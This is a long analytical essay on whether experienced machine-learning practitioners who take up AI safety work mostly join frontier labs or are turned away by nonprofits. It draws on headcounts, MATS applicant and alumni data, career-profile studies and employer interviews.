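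The difference between the two lab headcounts could matter more than any error in the totals, because it can change whether most experienced people work at labs. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of lab safety staff and 25% of outside staff are experienced. With McAleese's 85 lab staff and the corrected 519 outside, the labs would have 34 experienced people and everyone else 130, so about a fifth of the experienced workforce would be at labs. With Olson's 373 lab staff, the labs would have 149 experienced people, a narrow majority.

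On McAleese's figures, labs employ most of the experienced people only if the experienced share of their staff is more than about 6.1 times the share at outside organisations. That is hard to believe unless outside organisations are almost entirely junior. On Olson's figures, the share at labs would have to be more than 1.4 times as high, which would not be surprising.

There is some reason to expect such a difference. Going by the names in McAleese's table, about 130 of the 519 people outside the labs belong to university groups, where doctoral students usually do much of the research. One row is a student team at Harvard. The table also lists 20 people at MATS, without showing whether they are staff or fellows. But METR and the AI Security Institute do technical work much like that of a lab's capability-testing team, and may well employ people with similar backgrounds. The counts are not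 enough to establish whether the difference exists.

These counts also show where safety staff work at a given time, while the claim about diversion concerns where practitioners go when they take up safety work. The two can differ a great deal if labs have been growing faster than the rest of the field. If lab safety staff rose from 200 to 373 in one year while outside staff rose from 450 to 519, for example, labs would end the year with only 42% of the workforce but would account for 173 of the 242 added posts, or 71%. A person who entered the field that year would quite likely have joined a lab, even though most people already in it worked elsewhere.

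Measuring the flow would require at least two counts made in the same way, and a record of how many people had left and how many had changed teams within the company. McAleese's two estimates cover different sets of organisations. The Future of Life Institute has asked its question three times with the same definition of a technical safety team, so numbers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in two successive rounds would at least show net growth. The institute could also measure experience by asking how many years people had worked in machine learning before joining those teams.

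## Statistics on applicants

None of the headcounts recorded how experienced people were. Applicant statistics might be more useful, because application forms include questions about people's backgrounds and the nonprofits' complaint is about who applies. But each statistic covers only the people who applied to one programme, and only the questions on its form.

The most detailed figures concern the MATS fellowship. They cover five cohorts, numbered 6 to 10, the last of which ran in summer 2026.

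### Who applied to MATS

MATS's page *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications and the applicants' level of education. The last column here is the sum of each cohort's shares.

| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
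| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The share of doctoral applicants to the programme fell from 28% in cohort 9 to 8% in cohort 10. Their number fell from about 360 to about 180, while the whole pool grew by 70%. Taken at face value, this might suggest that labs are drawing experienced people away.

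But cohort 10's shares add up to only 75%, because MATS left out applicants with no recorded education level, who made up about a quarter of the pool, or some 550 people. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them belonged in the doctoral column, to 33%, if all did.

The fall in the doctoral share looks like an error in the data. If doctoral applicants had really become rare, another group's share should have risen, but the bachelor's share stayed at 35% and the other two fell. The form may have worded one of its options differently, so that the analysis didn't recognise the answer, although only the raw data could confirm that.

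In the table, the bachelor's share falls from 44% to 35% and the doctoral share rises over the first four cohorts, so the trend before cohort 10 was towards more credentials. MATS was also wrong, in its commentary on the table, to conclude that the bachelor's share had grown across cohorts and the doctoral share had shrunk modestly, and to infer that applicants were becoming less formally credentialed.

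The table comes from MATS (2026), a review of fellow selection that contains 31 analyses and is dated 10 May 2026. The review is unsigned and is not on MATS's own domain, but it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it, because the writer had the programme's internal application records and mentors' evaluations and used them to recommend changes to the next round of selection. One note about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The review looks like a planning document, and its counts deserve more trust than its commentary.

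Even a corrected doctoral share wouldn't measure experience. Only 2% of applicants to cohorts 6 to 9 are listed under "no college", although a fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, according to figures Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution. The "bachelor's" category must therefore include undergraduates, and the "doctoral" category probably includes current doctoral students. If so, it would group a first-year doctoral student with someone who had led a research team for a decade.

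By Kidd's account, about 15% of fellows hold doctorates, while 28% of cohort 9's applicants were in the doctoral column. The gap may mean nothing, because the applicant figure probably includes students. If both figures counted only people with doctorates, MATS would be turning them away at an unusually high rate, which would support the rejection explanation.

The totals count applications, and some people apply more than once. Seven people applied twice to cohort 10, so it had 2,203 applicants. Of these, 567 had also applied to an earlier cohort, according to figures in MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The five cohorts received 7,022 applications in total, from a smaller, unknown number of people. Repeat applicants don't explain the growth, because cohort 10 had more first-time applicants (1,633) than cohort 9 had applicants of any kind.

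### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Until cohort 10, each mentor's group, or stream, largely reviewed its own applicants. MATS then introduced a central three-stage process, and MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports the numbers.

In the first stage, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. In the second stage, a language model graded the applications against set criteria, and 804 applicants went through. They then applied to particular streams, which invited 519 of them to an interview or work test and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of these (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

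The second stage removed the most people, and its scoring could put experienced engineers at a disadvantage. In the empirical track, which drew 1,683 applicants, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine-learning engineering was half of technical execution, so it accounted for only 17.5% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with distant experience but otherwise full marks would have lost a fifth of their total score.

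An engineer who had spent ten years building recommendation systems might therefore lose points both for having done little research and for having done it on the wrong subject. Their references may also have counted against them. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind, and an engineer at an ordinary technology company is unlikely to have one.

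All this makes the rejection explanation plausible for machine-learning practitioners, but MATS breaks its numbers down by track rather than by years worked, so they don't show how many experienced people it turned down. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested whether coding-test results, education, familiarity with various skills and reviewers' scores predicted a fellow's later performance, but it did not include years of professional experience. MATS has applicants' résumés, so it could work out their years of experience and rerun the analysis with that information.

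Those tests also suggest that MATS could easily be turning away good people. In three cohorts, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Scores on the coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. But mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, so the coding test may look less useful than it is, as SAT scores did in the college studies.

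The published numbers also don't distinguish applicants who were rejected from those who withdrew, because MATS recorded the furthest stage each person reached and had no category for withdrawals. An engineer who left midway for a job at Anthropic would look the same in the data as one whom every mentor had turned down.

### Why experienced practitioners may skip fellowships

Even if the data on MATS applicants included years of experience, the applicants would be a poor sample of the experienced practitioners who take up safety work. A senior engineer can apply directly for a safety job or, if already at a lab, move from another team. Employers also seek such people out, and someone pursued by several employers has little reason to apply to a training programme. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how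 Britain's AI Security Institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields.

An established professional also gives up more than a student does to take a fellowship. MATS's *Summer 2025* programme required fellows to commit 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, although MATS could halve the hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. Even applying takes time that a person with a full-time job may not have. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its writer spent 22 hours on an application to MATS, including 13 on the forms for individual streams, and received no offer.

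MATS recruits from a much wider group than experienced practitioners. For autumn 2026, it invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience to apply. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was also considering a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers, which suggests that the standard fellowship does not suit them. A shortage of senior applicants at MATS would support the small-pool explanation only if senior people who wanted safety work normally applied to fellowships, and there is little reason to think they do.

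MATS is a nonprofit, but its mentors include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some applicants presumably see the fellowship as a way into a lab. Applying to MATS therefore doesn't show a preference for nonprofits over labs either. The earlier formula for the experienced share of outside applicants doesn't fit MATS, because its applicants could include people who would accept only a lab job.

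### Lab fellowships

Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship. It reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 but does not say how many people applied. Kidd put the fellowship's acceptance rate at about 2%. He said that MATS, for its latest cohort at the time, accepted 4% to 5% of everyone who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who went on to apply to mentors. He attributed the difference to Anthropic's famous name and MATS's larger number of places.

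If the 2% rate held for all 200 fellows, Anthropic would have received about 10,000 applications, more than MATS received for five cohorts. Kidd was giving a rough figure for another organisation's programme, so the total could be far off.

Even popularity on that scale wouldn't show that experienced people favour labs more than juniors do. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they need no doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, so it may attract an even larger proportion of newcomers than MATS does.

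OpenAI has invited "external researchers, engineers, and practitioners" to a pilot safety fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. That wording may appeal more to people with established careers. But neither fellowship covers applicants for ordinary jobs on lab safety teams, and experienced practitioners who want to work at a lab are more likely to apply for those jobs.

### Hiring rounds outside the labs

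Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave a rare count of applicants for technical roles. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session about a hiring round, a staff member reported 53 applicants so far for its technical AI safety roles, about half as many as for its AI governance roles. The staff member expected the technical roles to attract far fewer people than safety research jobs at labs, partly because the labs were better known among suitable candidates and paid more.

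Someone who was hiring gave this diversion explanation, but the figure of 53 applicants is only slight evidence for it. The comparison with labs was based on an expectation, not a count. The deadline had not yet arrived, and many people apply just before a deadline. The jobs were also at a funder, and technical people may prefer doing research to funding it. The figure would be just as unsurprising if few people wanted technical safety work anywhere.

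The same staff member's experience of earlier hiring rounds fits the rejection explanation better. Without the top one to three candidates, the team often wouldn't have hired anyone, and some rounds ended without a hire. The staff member tentatively thought the bar had been somewhat too high. This doesn't show how experienced the rejected candidates were.

Totals from other employers are larger but less relevant, because they don't distinguish machine-learning practitioners from other applicants, and a generalist post may attract hardly any practitioners. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager also described finding at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready to advance. An employer with one vacancy and 20 promising candidates has to turn down able people, so it isn't simply short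 of talent.

Employers can also unintentionally put off senior applicants. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that the Existential Risk Alliance, a nonprofit, accepted 31 of 631 applicants for its summer research fellowship. The organisers later decided they should have stated more clearly what level of experience they wanted. If a programme leaves this vague, experienced people may assume it is for students and not apply.

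In its review of evidence on hiring, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports from its author's own research that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that many take fewer people than they have room for. When a fellowship has empty places, lack of space can't explain every rejection. Either most applicants are unsuitable or the selectors are failing to recognise some who would do well. The first possibility is compatible with a small pool and the second with the rejection explanation, but acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between them.

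### Offers that people turn down

Even fewer figures are available on declined offers. MATS reports that 126 people received offers, but not how many accepted. Each cohort has about 120 fellows, so perhaps nearly everyone accepted, or perhaps people on the waiting list replaced those who declined.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one such refusal. The applicant interviewed with 12 mentors, was accepted by five, and then chose another opportunity. A count of offers would include this person as a success for MATS, without showing that they went elsewhere or whether they went to a lab.

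Anthropic's figures come a little closer to a refusal rate. It advertised its fellowship by saying that more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and later announced that over 35% of fellows had joined the company. If these figures were exact and covered the same people, about one in eight of those with offers would have declined.

They are probably not the same people, and both percentages are minimums. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a different offer rate, 25% to 50%. If 50% received offers and 35% joined, three in ten of the fellows with offers would have turned them down. At 25%, more fellows would have joined than received offers, which is impossible if the figures describe the same cohorts.

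Even an accurate refusal rate for Anthropic would be weak evidence about diversion, because a fellow who turns the company down may be going to a nonprofit. Testing the diversion explanation requires the number of experienced people who turn down nonprofits for labs. Nonprofits could collect it by asking everyone who withdraws or declines an offer where they are going and how long they have worked in machine learning.

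## Records of where people went

A nonprofit that loses a candidate can often find out later where the person went, because many people list their jobs publicly. Career records can also cover people who never applied to a nonprofit. The most complete records are of fellowship alumni, most of whom are young (the median MATS fellow is 27). Records of people who already had careers are less complete, and they rarely show whether a new job was in safety.

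### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in control, which is research on how to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to. Another 29% did alignment research independently, and one person worked on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful).

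The survey is now largely out of date, and it did not report what share of people worked at labs. When a reader asked whether the 49% included safety roles at labs, MATS replied that people in those roles had generally chosen that category. Nearly all of the 35 people in it could therefore have worked at labs, or nearly all elsewhere. MATS said it was looking up each person's employer and would publish the results separately.

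The categories were also imprecise. Three alumni described their work as capabilities, two of them too late to be counted in the statistics. According to the descriptions MATS quoted, one worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", which could have gone in either category. Another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third helped safety start-ups.

MATS's later figures are higher but no more specific. In autumn 2025 MATS advertised that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. It said this included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, several nonprofits "and more". MATS didn't count labs separately, so the number of people at them could be 40 or 180. For the next round MATS repeated the figure of about 80%, but for alumni in general, and put the total number of fellows at 446. By 2026 the total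 had reached 631 and the share in safety was 75%, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which again groups labs with other employers. The share may have fallen only because the newest alumni had had less time to find jobs.

### A survey that puts almost everyone at a lab

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its review of fellow selection analysed 106 of those replies and gave the percentage of each cohort at a "frontier lab" and at an "AI safety org". The table below converts those percentages into numbers of people. The last column gives the smallest number of people who could have been in both categories.

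| Latest cohort | Respondents | "Frontier lab" | "AI safety org" | In both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) | 7 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 3 (50%) | 5 (83%) | 2 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 10 (91%) | 11 (100%) | 10 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 8 (67%) | 12 (100%) | 8 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 (100%) | 8 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 12 |
| 8.0 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 15 (100%) | 13 |
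| 8.1 | 18 | 18 (100%) | 17 (94%) | 17 |
| All | 106 | 86 (81%) | 101 (95%) | 81 |

If taken at face value, the figure of 81% of respondents working at frontier labs would strongly support the first part of the diversion claim, but at least 81 of the 106 people are in both columns. Some overlap makes sense, because MATS's second category includes for-profit safety organisations and someone at Anthropic might well choose both. Still, the overlap means that the second column can't be used to count people outside the labs.

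The lab column is hard to believe in any case. Cohort 8 took place in summer 2025, and that autumn MATS wrote in an advertisement that 75 of 98 researchers were continuing into a six-month extension. That leaves 23 people who could have gone straight into a job, yet the table lists 31 respondents from cohorts 8.0 and 8.1 at frontier labs. Some respondents may have named the lab where their mentor worked, or whoever analysed the survey may have misread a question. Missing answers don't explain the discrepancy, because MATS counted them as "no", which would lower the percentages.

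It is also implausible that 81% of all 446 fellows went to labs. That would be about 361 people, almost as many as the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies.

MATS's commentary puts 50% to 80% or more of respondents at a safety organisation, but its own table shows 83% to 100%. The samples are also tiny (the 100% for cohort 5.1 represents four people), and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. These figures don't support even a rough estimate of the share who went to frontier labs. A list of employers' names, which MATS was compiling in 2024, would be far more useful.

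### A study of 647 profiles

An independent researcher went through the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, so the results don't depend on who replies. The researcher extracted the data with AI tools, then manually judged who worked in AI safety. Most of the published analysis is about movement between fellowships. Of these people, 21.5% had done more than one fellowship, and 11.1% had done another after the one that put them in the study.

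A reader asked how many worked at frontier labs and in what roles. The researcher's rough estimate was 4.5%, or around 30 people, but this excluded anyone explicitly on a lab safety team.

The 4.5% figure leaves out fellows on lab safety teams, the people the diversion explanation is about. Labs would employ about a tenth of all fellows if another 5% were on those teams, and nearly half if another 40% were. The 4.5% figure is consistent with either case. It is mainly relevant to a different worry, that fellowships train people who then go to work on making AI more powerful.

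Even a complete count of how many of the 647 went to labs would need to be broken down by type of fellowship. Three of the fellowships (GovAI, Talos and IAPS) focus on governance and account for 192 places, against 218 for MATS. Policy researchers may have few reasons to join a lab safety team, so including them would lower the share who went to labs and would not help us learn where engineers go. The raw data could still be useful, and the researcher offers access on request. Someone could add each person's current team and how many years they had worked in machine learning before the fellowship.

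One fellowship, at Anthropic, reports that at least 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety, though people who choose to work under Anthropic mentors are unusually likely to want a job there. Across all 200 or more fellows, that rate would mean at least 70 people, compared with the 40 full-time equivalents in safety that McAleese gave for the whole company in September 2025. This also suggests that his figure was low or soon went out of date.

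### Movement between companies

The largest datasets on people with established careers come from firms that analyse public profiles. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, tracks more than 650 million professionals. Fortune (2025) reported that, in SignalFire's data, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, compared with the reverse, was almost 11 to 1.

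Company size alone could account for much of those ratios, so they are weaker evidence of a preference for Anthropic than they appear. Suppose DeepMind had 5,500 engineers and Anthropic 500, and 1% of each moved to the other company. Then 55 people would move to Anthropic and five to DeepMind, a ratio of 11 to 1, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to move. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because DeepMind has a larger and longer-serving team, but still found the scale striking, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

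In a newer analysis, the British company Zeki Data followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere, which could include start-ups, universities and nonprofits.

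Neither dataset separates safety staff from other staff. An engineer who leaves DeepMind's alignment team for Anthropic's counts the same as one who leaves to train larger models. Both engineers already worked at a lab, so neither move brings anyone new into the field. Zeki also excludes managers, so a researcher promoted to lead a safety team could drop out of its data.

Zeki's growth figures are more relevant. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, but only 27% at DeepMind. If Anthropic's safety teams had kept pace with the rest of its technical staff, they would have grown to about two and a half times their size each year. Recent entrants to AI safety would then be much more concentrated at labs than the safety workforce as a whole. Nobody has published figures on whether the safety teams kept pace.

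Profile data can easily miss the moves that matter here, as one academic study of labour flows shows. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI-related words, and counted a move only when someone changed ultimate parent company. Their count would therefore leave out an engineer who went from Google's advertising business to Google DeepMind, or one who joined a lab's safeguards team from elsewhere in the same lab. The study also excludes moves between its three regional markets, such as from a European firm to an American one.

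Searching for safety-related job titles would not work well either. One MATS alumnus at Anthropic works mainly on safety and alignment, according to MATS, but has the generic title Member of Technical Staff.

Li and colleagues do provide a baseline. In 2022, 73% of the people who left AI jobs for another firm went to the top tenth of firms by number of arrivals, up from 56% in 2010. For other workers the share was about 83% throughout. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new doctorates in AI go straight into industry. So if most experienced people who entered safety joined a few large companies, that might reflect where people with these skills usually go rather than anything specific to safety.

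### Senior people who changed sides

Individual careers at least show which routes exist. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, according to Anthropic. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic from OpenAI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the grant-maker after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith had led a team investigating beliefs about the potential impact of advanced AI, so the nonprofit lost a senior employee, though not a machine-learning engineer.

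People have also left frontier labs. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to the nonprofit METR. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research in the same month, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Both had raised concerns about increasingly capable AI systems. These moves matter for the diversion explanation because they show that some people with lab experience do become available to outside organisations.

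Moves from universities and ordinary technology companies are harder to find, at least for senior people. Johannes Treutlein went to Anthropic in 2024 after starting a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but that was an early-career move. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had left a job as a machine-learning engineer to join the fellowship, and thought staying might have made them a better engineer. The survey results don't show where that person works now.

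In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and staff-level (senior) engineers to apply for a paid residency of six weeks to six months, which aims to move them into full-time AI research at Anthropic or elsewhere. Applications closed on 22 November, so there are no results yet. The residency doesn't require a background in machine learning, so some people who join through it, such as a physics professor, might not count as experienced machine-learning practitioners.

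### Why a list of moves can't give a proportion

In a longer list of examples like these, the share of people who joined labs would depend mostly on which moves became news. Suppose 100 experienced people joined labs and another 100 joined outside organisations, and the press reported half of the moves to labs but only 5% of the others. A list drawn from the press would have 50 lab moves and five others, so 91% of people would appear to have joined labs when only half did.

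The most famous moves may not involve safety. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Nolan describes both as losses in the competition for top AI talent and does not connect either with a safety team.

Two automatically compiled lists by Keenable show how much the results depend on the rules for inclusion. *Frontier lab talent flows* (2026) has 41 publicly reported moves between labs from January 2025 to late August 2026, while another list (2026) has 21 for almost the same period. The longer list excludes moves that involve other kinds of employer, and the shorter one covers only eight labs, so everyone in either list ends up at a lab by construction.

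A complete list of even a small group is more informative, because its members weren't picked for where they went. Several people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. A forum commenter later checked the seven people who had been on the team that became OpenAI's Alignment team at that time, and found that four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Another commenter accepted the count but thought the picture could change if one gave senior people more weight or looked beyond that team.

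### A sample that could

A proper study would choose whom to follow before looking at where they ended up. A reasonable group would be everyone with at least five years of paid machine-learning research or engineering who started a job mainly in technical safety during 2024 or 2025. Researchers could repeat the calculation with thresholds of three and ten years to check whether the result depends on the definition of experience.

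One way to find these people is to follow machine-learning practitioners in general and see who enters safety. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) used this kind of design for another question, comparing where 4,181 authors in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, published in 2015–20 and in 2021–26. The group was large enough to compare newer and older authors, and the shift away from the field's own conferences was about the same at every career age. Safety work is much rarer. If 1% of a group that size took it up, there would be only 42 careers to study, and the margin of error on the share who went to frontier labs would be about 15 percentage points.

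Starting from safety jobs would be more efficient, provided the list of jobs was good. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a model for building part of that list. It collected safety papers from 35 research groups, individual authors and further organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and Britain's AI Security Institute. A list of people who wrote such papers would be a good start, but it would miss many production engineers, as McAleese's count probably did. To include them, researchers would need the labs' staff lists, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

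The study would also need past staff lists, because current ones omit people who have left. SignalFire found that 80% of people hired by Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Someone who joined a lab safety team in 2024 and left in 2025 still entered the field through a lab, so the study should count them as having gone to one.

#### What counts as a move

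The usual definitions of a career move would leave out many of the relevant people. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) counted a professor as having moved only if none of their employers in one year still employed them in the next. It excluded internal changes and exits from academia. These rules suit comparisons of universities, but here they would exclude professors who leave for a lab, professors who join a lab part-time and keep a university post, and engineers who transfer to a safety team within their company. A study of safety careers should include all three groups and report internal transfers separately, so readers can see the result with and without them.

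Researchers should count a fellowship as a step on the way to a job, since some people do two in a row. They should also follow each person for at least two years. Treutlein, for example, was a doctoral student just after MATS and an Anthropic employee a year or two later.

#### Judging experience from a résumé

Counting someone's years of machine-learning experience requires judging which of their past work involved machine learning. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts a similar judgement on a large scale, estimating that about 1,100 of more than three million employees at IT consultancies could do machine-learning research. To check the method, two reviewers rated 585 résumés by hand. The best version of the method identified 79% of the people the reviewers had judged capable and excluded 93% of the rest.

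Even at that accuracy, classification errors could make labs and other employers look more alike than they are. In the earlier illustration, 40% of lab safety staff and 25% of outside staff are experienced. A classifier with the same error rates would label about 36% and 25% as experienced, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 11.

Error rates that differ between employers would be worse. When Schons and colleagues applied their method to Anthropic, they counted nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees. There they had only keyword searches, with no language model reading individual résumés, and they took their starting assumptions from consultancies. A study that compares labs with nonprofits should therefore have people rate résumés from both with the current employer hidden, and use software only after checking it separately on each group.

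#### Sample size and missing people

The sample wouldn't need to be very large. In the illustration with 40% and 25% experienced, Olson's count of 373 lab staff would give labs 53% of the experienced people. Random samples of 200 from each side would put that share between about 48% and 59%, with 95% confidence. With McAleese's count of 85 lab staff, the labs' share would be only about a fifth. The estimate depends far more on the total number of lab safety staff than on a few hundred extra résumés, so most of the effort should go into the staff lists.

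Researchers will also fail to trace some people, but they can trace more by combining sources. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* reports what happened to 192 of 294 graduates, or 65%. Survey replies supplied 66 of those outcomes, covering 22% of the graduates, and the college found the other 126 through LinkedIn and similar sources.

Even tracing 65% of people leaves a lot of room for error. If a study traced 130 of 200 experienced entrants and found 78 of them at labs, the lab share would be 60% among those traced, but it could be anywhere from 39% to 74% among all 200, depending on where the other 70 went. People at secretive companies may be especially hard to trace, so the missing entrants may not resemble the rest.

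This would show where experienced people went, but not why outside organisations failed to hire them. To learn why, researchers would have to ask each person where else they had applied, which organisations had rejected them or made an offer, and whether they would have taken a nonprofit job if no lab had hired them.

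## Interviews with employers and experienced applicants

Interviews can reveal what career records don't show, such as whether a nonprofit turned down an engineer who later joined Anthropic. Employers interviewed recently say that people able to supervise others are scarce and that labs fill many safety posts with existing staff. Experienced applicants describe long searches that often end in rejection, but hardly any of these applicants can be clearly identified as having worked in machine learning.

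### Whom MATS interviewed

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 people who hire for AI safety organisations, lead research at them or fund them. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote up the results. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field and included labs, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the conversations were about technical work.

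MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and "not a quantitative study". It doesn't state how many of the 23 interviewees worked for each kind of employer, or how many made each point, so its account of how labs hire may rest mainly on a few people. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains junior researchers for these employers and asks readers for donations to run more programmes. Some of its findings go against that interest, though. For example, interviewees thought that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

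### How a shortage of supervisors makes employers selective

A senior researcher can guide only so many junior ones before the quality of the work drops. Once a team's senior people have no time left, another junior may hinder the team more than they help, even if a funder would pay the salary. The team therefore looks for people who can choose their own direction and work alone from the start, and these are usually experienced researchers. A bad hire also does more damage when nobody has time to put it right, so managers want strong evidence before they make an offer. According to MATS Research, they put most trust in having worked with the candidate or in an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know, and less in credentials, interviews and even publications.

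An experienced outsider can easily fail at that last step. An engineer with twelve years at a cloud company may be the independent person a team needs, but nobody there has worked with them or knows their referees. A 25-year-old who has spent three months with a well-known safety researcher has a more useful reference. The same shortage can therefore make an organisation want experienced people and also turn them away, so a nonprofit could sincerely complain about scarcity while rejecting people who could have relieved it.

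The shortage also magnifies any loss of senior staff. Suppose a nonprofit has two senior researchers, each supervising four juniors, the most they can manage. Hiring a third would make room for four more juniors. If one of the original two left for a lab instead, the nonprofit would lose that person and the supervision of four others. Even a small flow of senior people to labs could therefore do a lot of harm outside them. But the interviews don't establish that labs took the missing supervisors, and a young, fast-growing field would be short of them anyway. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026, roughly three to four times the 604 technical staff in McAleese's corrected count.

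Labs are short of people too. In February 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team described people as "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". Its leader, Rohin Shah, estimated that increasing staff by up to 25% would be worth about ten times as much as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Beyond that, if the team grew quickly, an extra person could make it worse off. Some larger organisations in the MATS interviews had the capacity to take on more people, but their internal headcount rules did not allow it.

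Senior people who join a lab can still help researchers elsewhere. Around ten members of the DeepMind team did substantial mentoring outside the company, and over a year they supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. That is about five researchers per mentor, roughly the same as for a supervisor in the nonprofit example. This mentoring helps train junior researchers, but it doesn't give a nonprofit someone to run a team day to day.

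AI coding tools may be increasing competition for experienced people. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice when generated code is poorly designed, while junior engineers more often accept code that somebody has to rewrite later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Kidd, by contrast, thinks young people have an edge because they are used to the newest tools. Both could be true, since a young engineer could be quicker with an agent and still be worse at judging its output. MATS told a commenter that it had not formally checked the accuracy of the predictions from its 2024 interviews, so there is no track record for judging these.

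### Engineers who move into safety within a lab

The shortage of supervisors affects every kind of employer. Internal hiring is a way of coping with it that is open mainly to labs, because few nonprofits have a large engineering department to draw on. MATS Research found that labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for production work, as distinct from safety research. Such a hire goes roughly like this:

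1. A lab wants to turn a research result into something that runs in a product, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests without getting in the way of ordinary ones.
2. The work calls for a senior engineer who can find their way around the company's own code. In its 2024 interviews MATS heard that many developers dropped into a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's "risk drowning".
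3. The lab already employs people who know that code. The hiring manager can look at their work and ask colleagues about them, so they come with the kind of reference that employers trust most.
4. One of these engineers changes teams. They don't apply to an outside organisation or join a fellowship, and their employer stays the same, as their job title may too.
5. The lab advertises the engineer's old post, perhaps in training infrastructure, and hires someone from the wider technology industry. The replacement never applied for a safety job, so no count of safety applicants includes them.

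The field has now gained an experienced safety worker, but the nonprofits' applicant lists, the alumni surveys and the data on moves between companies have not changed.

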